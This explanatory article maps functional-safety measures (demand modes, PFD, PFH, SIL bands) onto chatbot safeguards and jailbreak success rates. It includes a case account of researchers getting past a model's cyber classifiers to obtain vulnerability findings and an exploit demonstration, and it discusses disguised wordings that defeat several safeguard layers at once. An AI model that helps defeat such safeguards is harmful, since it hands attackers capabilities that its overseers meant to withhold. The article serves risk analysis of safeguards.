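# Harmful requests as demands on a safety function: can jailbreak success rates be read as probability of failure on demand?

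## What do "demand" and "probability of failure on demand" mean in functional safety?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident, such as a valve that opens before a vessel bursts or a signal that stops a train. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued in 1998 and revised in 2010. The standard covers protective systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Some industries have their own standards based on it, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry, which includes oil, gas and chemicals.

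Functional safety engineers describe a protective function by its demand rate, which is how often it is called on, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is how likely it is to fail when called on. A chatbot's safeguards can be described the same way, with a harmful request as the demand and a successful jailbreak as the failure. This is an analogy, and the engineering terms carry assumptions that aren't obvious from their names.

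### Hazards, safety functions and demands

IEC 61508 uses the term "equipment under control" for the plant or machine that could do harm. One example is a chemical vessel that can overheat and burst. Overheating is the hazard, and a control system normally keeps the temperature within limits. A safety function is the action a protective system must take to achieve or maintain a safe state when a particular hazard threatens. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 5 of the standard's third edition, gives the example of a valve that opens at a set temperature and lets water into the vessel. The safe state is a vessel too cool to burst. Such a function usually needs a sensor, a logic solver (the computer or relay that triggers the action) and a final element such as the valve. If there is only one of each, the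 failure of any of them defeats the function. The system can also include a person, such as an operator who reads a display and acts on it.

A demand is an event or condition that requires the safety function to act. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, note that IEC 61511 never formally defines the word. They take it to mean a process state or event, specified beforehand, that requires a response. The vessel's designers choose the temperature in advance and the sensor measures it, so there is little room to argue afterwards about whether a demand occurred. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, attribute demands on a process plant to failures of the ordinary control system or to events outside its control, such as a fire.

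### The three demand modes and the SIL table

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions by how often demands occur. In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands occur no more than once a year. High-demand mode is the same except that demands occur more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation.

Hamilton (2026), in *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety*, uses the household smoke alarm to illustrate low-demand mode. Its sensor runs day and night, but only smoke counts as a demand, and smoke is rare. By contrast, Lundteigen and Rausand class railway signalling as continuous, because setting signals and switches is both the system's normal work and critical to safety.

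Low-demand mode used to have a second condition, that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are deliberate checks for hidden faults. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High…* reproduces this condition from a 2005 IEC text. A function tested every four years, for example, was not in low-demand mode if demands came more than once every two years. The 2010 definitions, which Hamilton quotes, keep only the annual limit.

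The mode determines which measure of reliability applies. For low-demand functions it is the PFD, or more precisely its average over time, PFDavg. For high-demand and continuous functions it is the PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. (The P comes from an older name, "probability of dangerous failure per hour".) For each measure, the standard sets four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below.

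| SIL | Low-demand mode: PFDavg | High-demand and continuous mode: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 function therefore fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* puts process shutdown functions typically at SIL 2, last-line protections such as the isolation of an oil well at SIL 3, and critical railway signalling functions often at SIL 4. The table also limits how low a target anyone may set for a single protective system, to 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, these limits reflect what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

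### Where a PFD comes from

Suppose a valve develops dangerous faults that nobody notices, at a constant rate of λ per hour. A technician tests it every τ hours and repairs whatever the test reveals. Just after a test the valve works. After t hours, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as that product is small. The probability thus climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, falls back to zero at the next test, and climbs again. Its average is half the peak:

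PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

This formula is for a single channel, a function with no backup component. The rate λ covers only "dangerous undetected" failures. Faults that automatic diagnostics catch add little to the probability of failure on demand, provided someone repairs them promptly or the plant shuts itself down.

With λ at 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours), the formula gives a PFDavg of about 0.018, which is in the SIL 1 band. Monthly tests of the same hardware lower it to about 0.0015, which is in the SIL 2 band.

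So this PFD is the probability that the equipment has already failed, unnoticed, when the demand comes. The demand does not cause the failure; a valve, for example, may have failed days earlier. The 2010 edition defines PFD as a form of unavailability, the probability that an item is unable to do its job at a given instant. Its average over time equals the proportion of time that the protection is not working.

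Software fits this definition badly, because a program can be available throughout and still give the wrong response to certain inputs. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, concludes that the probability of a wrong response per demand, which statistical testing tries to estimate, is a different quantity from the standard's PFDavg. Under the chapter's assumptions, a program with a PFDavg of zero can have any probability of failure per demand. The two quantities are less separate than this suggests, because the standard's notes also count "genuine on demand failures" towards PFD. The demand itself causes these failures, with a fixed probability each time. But λτ/2 leaves them out, and according to the same notes, proof tests cannot detect them.

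IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures, such as a valve that corrodes and sticks, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design and include all software failures. The draft of Part 1 states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The standard instead prescribes methods for avoiding and controlling the faults that cause them, and a developer who meets all its requirements may claim the target figure.

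### From PFD to accidents

The PFD alone does not determine how often accidents happen. If d demands arrive each year, and each has the same probability of finding the protection out of action, the expected number that get through is the product of the two:

hazardous event rate = demand rate × PFD

Multiplying one demand every two years by a PFD of 0.01 gives 0.005 hazardous events a year, or one every 200 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, another reprint of IEC's explanations, restricts this calculation to cases where the protective system is adequately independent of the equipment and its control system. If the control system and the protective system rely on the same faulty thermometer, the fault that creates the demand also disables the protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it makes the actual rate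 of hazardous events higher than the calculated one.

The formula also fails when demands are frequent, but for a different reason. If the valve with the annual test and a PFDavg of 0.018 faces a demand every hour, the formula predicts an accident about every 56 hours, yet the valve breaks only about once in 28 years. The first demand after a break exposes the fault, an accident follows, and someone repairs the valve. There cannot be more accidents than breaks, so the relevant number is the rate of breaking, which for a single channel is the PFH.

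A single equation covers both cases. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, an article by the chipmaker, gives it as the Henley–Kumamoto equation:

hazardous event rate = λ × (1 − e^(−dτ/2))

where d is now the number of demands per hour. When demands are rare compared with tests, the bracket is close to dτ/2, and the result is d × λτ/2, the demand rate times the PFD. When demands are very frequent the bracket approaches 1 and the rate levels off at λ. As Analog Devices also notes, the two columns of the SIL table agree at one demand per 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year: a PFD of 0.1 at that demand rate gives 10⁻⁵ hazardous events per hour.

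### The flare drum

Lundteigen and colleagues work through a case near the boundary between the two measures. A flare knockout drum on a processing plant collects gas from equipment that needs to release pressure. Its outlet stays shut until the pressure reaches a set level, and the gas then flows to the flare, which burns it. The hazardous event is the outlet staying closed when it should open. Demands come two to five times a year, so the function is only just in high-demand mode.

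The safety function consists of one pressure transmitter, one logic solver and one emergency valve. A mechanical backup opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable frequency of the hazardous event is 10⁻⁴ a year, and the paper's results imply that the backup fails one time in a hundred. The required PFD is the tolerable frequency divided by the product of the demand rate and the backup's failure probability. At two demands a year, this is 10⁻⁴ / (2 × 0.01), or 5 × 10⁻³. The longest permissible test interval follows from this PFD and the three devices' combined λ of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

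| Demands per year | Required PFD | SIL | Longest test interval, hours | Proof tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 2,439 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 976 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 | 488 | 18.0 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 244 | 35.9 |

If demands become ten times as frequent, the PFD must be ten times lower to keep the accident rate the same. The plant must also run about 1.8 proof tests for every demand, whatever the demand rate. If the tolerable frequency drops to 10⁻⁵ a year, the ratio rises to 18. At 20 demands a year, that means about 359 tests a year, nearly one a day. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the devices. They suggest giving some credit for real demands that the function handled correctly, since each one also tests the function.

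Under PFH, with the same tolerable frequency and the same backup, the function may fail dangerously at most 0.01 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That limit is in the SIL 1 band regardless of how many demands arrive. But the three devices fail at 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, almost four times the limit, and more frequent testing would not help because the PFH formula for a single channel contains no test interval. PFD therefore gives a stricter SIL that the plant can meet by testing, while PFH gives a laxer SIL with a failure limit that this hardware misses. IEC 61511 permits both measures in high-demand mode and, as Lundteigen and colleagues complain, gives no guidance on how to choose.

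### Is once a year the right boundary?

Reliability researchers have objected for years to the division between low and high demand. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems*, call it "not easy to justify". Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, finds it "somewhat arbitrary" and derives an average PFD that depends on the demand rate, treating each demand as a test of the function. Hokstad would use that PFD, or the corresponding hazard rate, for both low and high demand, and regards PFH as most relevant to continuous mode.

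Ed Marszal, a member of the American committee on process safety systems since 1994, argues on the podcast of the consultancy Kenexis that what matters is whether a test or a demand is likely to reveal a fault first. If technicians test a function once in ten years and a demand comes every year, a demand will usually reveal the fault first, yet the current definition still counts the function as low-demand. Marszal thinks the annual boundary rests on the assumption that everyone tests about once a year, and it makes sense if they do. The discarded proof-test criterion at least used the right ratio, that of demands to tests.

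The third edition of IEC 61508 seems unlikely to settle the matter. A catalogue entry for IEC's new Part 4, which contains the definitions, lists the edition as still in development, with voting closing on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The catalogue entry's list of technical changes includes unspecified clarifications to definitions but does not mention demand modes. The 2025 draft of Part 1 kept separate SIL tables for low demand and for high or continuous demand, and IEC's draft of Part 4 still had an entry for each of the three modes. The new edition adds definitions for classes of AI software. It also requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but refers them to separate security standards for protection against such acts.

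### The terms for AI safeguards

For AI chatbots, a safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harm. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, which are the requests a safeguard is meant to stop it from fulfilling. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check users' messages or the chatbot's answers and block those they classify as harmful. Developers can also ban the accounts of people who keep trying. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a harmful request past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. To find jailbreaks before others do, developers use red teams, groups of testers who attack the system. Red teams often report an attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that obtain a harmful answer under stated rules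 for attempts, targets and grading.

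## How would a chatbot's safeguards be described as a safety function?

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software, and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). These include classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. In functional safety terms, the classifiers would perform the safety function for the model, as a relief valve does for a pressure vessel.

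### The mapping

| Term | Chemical vessel | Chatbot | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control | The vessel | The AI model | Close for classifiers, which are separate programs; forced for refusal training, which is part of the model |
| Hazard | Overheating | The model's ability to help with, for example, a cyberattack | Forced: the ability is always there, and it is also useful |
| Hazardous event | The vessel bursts | The model gives a harmful answer | Fairly close, but harm follows only if someone acts on the answer |
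| Demand | The temperature reaches a set level | A harmful request arrives | Forced: no instrument measures harmfulness |
| Safety function | Open the valve and let water in | Block the request or the answer | Close |
| Safe state | A cool vessel | A refusal, or an answer from a weaker model | Close |
| Dangerous failure | The valve stays shut | A jailbreak succeeds | Close in effect, forced in cause |
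| Spurious trip | The valve opens at a normal temperature | The safeguard refuses a benign request | Close, but developers cause some of these on purpose |

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, also includes IEC 61508's definitions of these terms. Equipment under control can serve "other activities" besides manufacturing and transport, so the term could cover a computer service. Harm, however, means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, which fits help with sabotaging a power station but is a poor fit for help with stealing private messages.

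The comparison with a safety function is weakest in how a demand is identified. A thermometer shows that the vessel has overheated whether or not the valve opens. With a chatbot, the classifier has to judge whether a request is harmful. It both detects the demand and responds to it, so a harmful request that it misses leaves no separate record that a demand occurred. The judgement can also depend on who is asking, since a security consultant and a criminal may type the same words.

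Refusal training is hard to place for a different reason. ISO/IEC lists three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. A classifier is a guard, but refusal training changes the model itself and is closer to safe design. Refusal training could also be compared to the vessel's ordinary control system. The classifier would then face a demand only when the model was about to comply with a harmful request, so it would face fewer demands and have a different PFD.

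The mapping also takes refusal to be a safe state, although a refusal can sometimes leave a person worse off.

### Precedents

No standard or paper appears to explicitly describe a chatbot's safeguards as a safety function. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It lists malicious inputs among the risk factors of AI systems, but it is about machinery, not people who misuse a chatbot. A newer specification, TS 22440, is still in draft. The comment period for Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026. The British standards body BSI says it covers the same three uses of AI and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

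Several papers come close. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts, and proposed a correction to their scores:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

This formula has the same form as demand rate times PFD, except that it gives harmful answers per query rather than per year. In Yu and colleagues' example, an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, failed to refuse 4.9% of prompts about hate and 19.4% of prompts for sexual content, a fourfold difference. But requests for sexual content were about 42 times as common in a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 170. Yu and colleagues mention SILs as an example of how engineers set acceptable risk, but the formula itself is one of their recommendations based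 on probabilistic risk assessment, a general engineering method for estimating how likely and how severe accidents are.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) takes PFD from IEC 61508 and combines it with the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real use. It concludes that reliability depends on the user as well as the software. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), a paper on machine learning in machinery, ties the permissible probability of a dangerous output to the PFH limit and how often other equipment calls on the component. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) deals with malfunction, and treats a program that monitors an AI component as a safety mechanism under the car industry's standard, ISO 26262.

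In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare SILs with the levels that AI companies use in their safety policies, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The comparison is loose because SILs rate reliability, whereas the companies' levels depend mainly on what a model can do. There is also no agreed way to derive a PFD from current safeguard tests. According to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the field lacks a systematic way to turn such tests into risk estimates that could guide decisions. The paper offers a worked argument to fill this gap.

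### Failure by input and failure by state

Whether a classifier fails depends on the input, since even one that is working properly can block one wording of a harmful request and pass another. This differs from a valve that is already broken, which fails on any demand.

The probability of failure then has to come from the mix of requests. If p(x) is the share of harmful requests that use wording x, and f(x) is the probability that the safeguard fails on that wording, then

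probability of failure per demand = Σ p(x) × f(x)

where the sum runs over all wordings. For a classifier that always treats the same text the same way, f(x) is either 0 or 1. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so for a whole system it can lie in between.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible wordings and the classifier misses two of them. If all are equally common, the probability of failure is 0.002. If half of all harmful requests use one of the two missed wordings, it rises to about 0.5, even though nothing in the classifier has changed or worn out. In practice, nobody can list all the wordings. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), an article on research at the US standards agency NIST, describes the ways to hide harmful intent in plain text as limitless.

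Testing a classifier also has a different effect from testing a valve. A technician who finds a stuck valve repairs it, but a wording that the classifier misses will keep getting through until the developers retrain the classifier or change the rules around it. Under the standard, this is a systematic failure, which only a change to the design or procedures can remove. The formula λτ/2 has no counterpart here because the classifier has no rate of wear λ, and more frequent tests don't help unless someone acts on the results.

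Some engineers doubt that a probability should be used here. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls measuring software safety through random failures technically infeasible, and warns that trying to do so distracts from design flaws. A pioneer interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls hearing the same objection when the field began. The reply was that most software has so many possible inputs that its failures can be treated as random, even though each has a definite cause. That reply works if the inputs come from a stable source. The resulting probability depends on both the classifier and the population of requests, so a test set with a different mix of requests can give a misleading estimate.

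A classifier can also fail by state. If its server crashes and the chatbot keeps running without the classifier, every harmful request reaches the model until someone notices. The ordinary PFD calculation suits that fault well, but a jailbreak works while everything is running as built. ISO/IEC's report refers to another standard, ISO 21448, for problems of this sort, which it calls performance limitations.

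### What counts as one demand?

A plant's pressure sensor may take many readings while the pressure is too high, but engineers count the whole episode as one demand. A chatbot's logs have no equally obvious unit. One demand could be a single prompt, a conversation, a user's account or a campaign (all the attempts one actor makes toward one harmful goal).

The choice can greatly change the PFD. In the following invented example, 16 people spend a month trying to get harmful help from a chatbot, some through several accounts. They receive eight harmful answers, spread unevenly.

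| Unit of demand | Demands in the month | Demands with at least one harmful answer | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,000 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Conversation | 200 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Account | 40 | 5 | 0.125 |
| Campaign | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The low-demand column of the SIL table, used here only for scale, would put the same safeguard in SIL 2 if each prompt counts as a demand, in SIL 1 if each conversation does, and below SIL 1 if each account or campaign does. The PFD varies about thirtyfold, but the number of hazardous events only halves, from eight to four. Multiplying a PFD per prompt by a number of campaigns would therefore give a meaningless result.

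No general formula converts one of these PFDs into another. The eight harmful answers average 0.5 per campaign. If they had been spread at random across campaigns, about 39% of the campaigns would have received at least one, compared with 25% in the table. The table's figure is lower because some people succeeded more than once, and only the logs record how often that happens.

The campaign is the closest counterpart to an episode of high pressure at the plant, since the person wants one harmful result and each prompt is a step toward it. It is also the hardest unit to observe, because an actor can spread the work over several accounts or companies. Most tests use the smallest unit, a single prompt. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed consist of isolated, single-turn exchanges. Companies also report results in other units, such as sessions. According to Tech Jacks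 Solutions, Anthropic's early figures for Fable 5 had the classifiers intervening in fewer than 5% of sessions. That percentage cannot be converted into a share of prompts without knowing how many prompts each session contained.

### Where failure begins

Defining a failure also requires a boundary between answers the safeguard must stop and answers it may let through. After the June release, Anthropic published its boundary for Fable 5, which divides cybersecurity requests into four classes. Several of these are "dual use", meaning useful to both attackers and defenders.

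| Class | Examples | Intended response | If it gets through | If the classifier blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block | Dangerous failure | Correct |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block for now | Dangerous if the user is an attacker | Correct, but at a cost to legitimate testers |
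| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large share | Mostly harmless | Deliberate spurious trip |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow | Correct | Spurious trip |

The last two columns apply functional safety terms that Anthropic does not use. In those terms, a request getting past the classifier can be anything from a dangerous failure to normal service. Dual-use requests also make demands hard to count, because the text of a request may not show which kind of user sent it.

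Part of the boundary between high and low risk moves as other models improve, whereas the temperature at which a vessel bursts does not depend on what other vessels can withstand. Anthropic classes the search for software flaws as high-risk when other widely available models could not easily find the flaws, and as low-risk when they could. An answer that counts as a dangerous failure in June can therefore no longer count as one in December because a competitor has released a better model.

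Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests in the low-risk class, and some benign ones, to create what it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The margin resembles the gap between the temperature at which the valve opens and the temperature at which the vessel would burst. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting more refusals of legitimate work to miss fewer harmful requests.

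Industrial engineers make the same trade-off. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, separates failures that prevent a protective action from failures that trigger one needlessly. Designers give priority to preventing the first kind, which is the dangerous one. But frequent needless trips reduce operating time and can hide real faults among the false alarms.

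Fable 5's safeguards disrupted some kinds of legitimate work much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that on one programming benchmark the safeguards sent 100% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In August Anthropic narrowed the corresponding margin for biology so that the classifier would block far fewer benign requests. Since the developer can move the margin, and a classifier that blocked every request would have a PFD of zero, a classifier's PFD means little unless the rate of spurious trips is reported with it.

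### The Fable 5 export controls

A public dispute over the boundary began three days after the release. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality in a reliable way, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

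Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. The statement also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

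The government's case is known mostly from officials' remarks. An official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Tom's Hardware reported a similar account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company received no details at first and never refused to fix anything.

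The legal website Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order or the reasons for it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026), but that evaluation is not public.

If the officials were right about the full abilities of Mythos 5, the bypass was a dangerous failure by any definition. If Anthropic was right, it was more like a valve opening a few degrees past its set point in a vessel with plenty of margin. The safeguard didn't act when it should have, but nothing hazardous followed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak and the system had worked as intended. On that view, the request was legitimate and so placed no demand on the safeguard.

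The published evidence favours Anthropic on the vulnerabilities, since weaker models could find them too. The exploit is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk in its list and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that specification, the classifiers missed something they were supposed to stop, even if the answer gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic published the list only after the dispute, whereas a plant's designers set the limit before anyone counts failures.

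The people who found the bypass were testers, not attackers. Plant operators would record their result as a failed test, which reveals a weakness but doesn't count as a real demand or an accident. No public record shows that anyone used the technique to cause harm. Anthropic has since drafted a jailbreak severity scale that would separate cases like this from more serious ones.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more refusals during routine coding. Because that figure covers only requests that use one known technique, it can't be read as an overall PFD below 0.01. It describes f(x) for a small group of wordings in the sum, not for the rest. The new classifier also changes the design,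 so results from the thousands of hours of testing before the launch may no longer apply. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic gives no overall failure rate for either.

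## Is a chatbot's safeguard a low-demand or a high-demand function?

Even if a developer published an overall failure rate for its safeguards, readers would also need to know how many harmful requests arrive to work out how many harmful answers get through. For example, a service might receive 1 billion requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Each harmful request counts as one demand, and the safeguards fail on 1% of them, a PFD of 0.01. These numbers are invented, and the real share of harmful requests is hard to establish.

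### A billion requests a day

The service receives 10,000 demands a day, or about 417 an hour. At a PFD of 0.01, the safeguard lets through 100 harmful answers a day, or about 4 an hour.

The safeguard is a high-demand function, because IEC 61508 sets the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year and this service receives 3.65 million. The safeguard would be in low-demand mode only if fewer than 1 request in 365 billion were harmful. The measure that applies is therefore PFH, the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1, the least strict level, requires a PFH below 10⁻⁵, and this service's four failures an hour are about 400,000 times that limit.

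Suppose the developer decides to tolerate one harmful answer a year, which may be stricter than necessary because many harmful answers never lead to harm. The required PFD is then

1 / 3,650,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷

This is about 36 times lower than 10⁻⁵, the lowest PFD that can be claimed for a single protective system under the SIL table. But one failure a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, eleven times the SIL 1 limit for PFH. A safeguard could therefore do better than the SIL 4 band on PFD while failing to qualify for any SIL on PFH.

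Several layers of protection could in principle reach the target together. If refusal training, an input classifier and an output classifier failed independently, each would need a PFD of only about 0.0065, which is in the SIL 2 band. But if the same disguised request can get past all three, they have a common-cause failure, and multiplying their PFDs greatly overstates the protection.

The largest real services are busier than the one in the example. Users of OpenAI's ChatGPT sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. With the example's prevalence and PFD, that traffic would produce 250 harmful answers a day. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* describes 2.5 billion as the latest daily figure OpenAI has disclosed, but the true number is probably higher by now. ChatGPT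 had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. If each user still sends as many messages as before, the total is about 4.3 billion a day.

This growth matters more for a chatbot than it would for a valve. When demands on a valve are frequent, the accident rate levels off at the rate at which the valve breaks. A jailbreak resembles what *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) calls a per-demand failure, which can happen only when a demand arrives and has a fixed probability each time. The frequency of such failures is the demand rate times that probability, so it keeps rising with demand. If traffic doubles and the mix of requests stays the same, the safeguard's PFH doubles too, even if the safeguard is unchanged.

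### Rare and grave hazards

The running example lumps all harmful requests together, but a safety function under IEC 61508 protects against a particular hazard. A chatbot's safeguards can be seen as performing several functions, such as one against biological weapons and another against ransomware, and these may operate in different modes.

Offshore drilling offers a precedent in the blowout preventer, a set of large valves on top of an oil well. Crews use part of it during ordinary drilling, for instance to hold the drill pipe, and also rely on it to seal the well if oil or gas escapes. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?*, point out that such equipment can be in high-demand mode when all demands are counted, while its safety-critical demands are rare enough for low-demand mode. They use PFD in that case because only the critical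 demands matter for safety.

A serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon could be a critical demand in this sense. Suppose, again only for illustration, that one such campaign reaches the service every five years and the developer tolerates one success in 1,000 years. The function would then be in low-demand mode, and the required PFD would be 0.001 / 0.2, or 0.005 per campaign. That is in the SIL 2 band, which many industrial shutdown systems meet.

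This result depends on counting each campaign as one demand. If a campaign consists of 500 prompts and each prompt counts as a demand, there are 100 demands a year, which puts the safeguard in high-demand mode. The required PFD falls to 10⁻⁵ per prompt, at the strict end of SIL 4, although the tolerated risk is the same. Expressed as a PFH, the tolerated rate of one success in 1,000 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is again in the SIL 2 band.

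The case for low-demand mode also depends on knowing that serious campaigns are rare. A plant's engineers can estimate the demand rate from records of how often the control system fails. The number of people who try to build a biological weapon depends on people's intentions and could rise if word spread that a chatbot would help. With 100 campaigns a year instead of one every five years, the function would be in high-demand mode even if each campaign counted as a single demand, and the required PFD would be 500 times lower.

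### Does screening every message make the function continuous?

Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, another reprint of IEC's explanations, distinguishes the modes by when the protective system influences the equipment. In demand mode, the system has no influence until a demand arrives, as with anti-lock brakes. In continuous mode, it controls the equipment all the time, as a burner control does in a furnace, and a dangerous failure leads to a hazard unless something else intervenes. A classifier that reads every message looks like a function in continuous mode, but under this distinction constant reading alone does not make it one.

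By that test, a classifier that lets benign messages through unchanged is in demand mode, like the household smoke alarm. Refusal training is more plausibly in continuous mode because the trained model produces every answer.

In the running example, the choice makes little difference. If the classifier stopped working, the next harmful request would arrive after about nine seconds on average. The standard uses PFH for both modes, and Ed Marszal's podcast for Kenexis calls the separation between them "a distinction without a difference".

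For the rare hazard, however, the choice of mode matters a great deal. Suppose the classifier goes offline ten times a year, for an hour each time, while the chatbot keeps answering. Ten dangerous failures a year give a PFH of about 1.1 × 10⁻³, more than 100 times the SIL 1 limit. The same outages make the classifier unavailable 0.11% of the time. In low-demand mode, that adds about 0.0011 to the PFD, which on its own would fit in the SIL 2 band. The low-demand result is more sensible if the critical request comes at a single moment, but a campaign that lasts for weeks is more likely to coincide with an outage.

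### One service, millions of users

A SIL normally describes one protective system at one installation, whereas a chatbot is a single system that millions of people share. The draft scope that BSI reproduces covers high-volume products as well as custom ones, but identical valves installed in a thousand plants still count as separate functions.

If 3.65 million plants each had one demand a year and a PFD of 0.01, together they would have 100 accidents a day, the same as the chatbot's daily number of harmful answers. Yet each plant's function would be in low-demand mode, and each owner would expect one accident a century. The chatbot therefore looks bad partly because its failures are added up across an entire service, which the standard does not do for a product line.

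A developer could try to divide the total among its users instead. If 250 million people each send four requests a day, the average user accounts for one demand every 68 years and one harmful answer every 6,800 years. Those rates would put the safeguard in low-demand mode, or at SIL 3 if measured by PFH.

This division is misleading because most of the people at risk are not users. The danger from a plant falls on its workers and neighbours, so it makes sense to set a limit for each plant. Someone who obtains help with a cyberattack can harm people anywhere, so the risk to each person depends on the total number of successful requests. Chatbot failures are also linked, whereas valves in separate plants usually stick at different times. A wording that gets past the classifier for one user can work for everyone who learns it.

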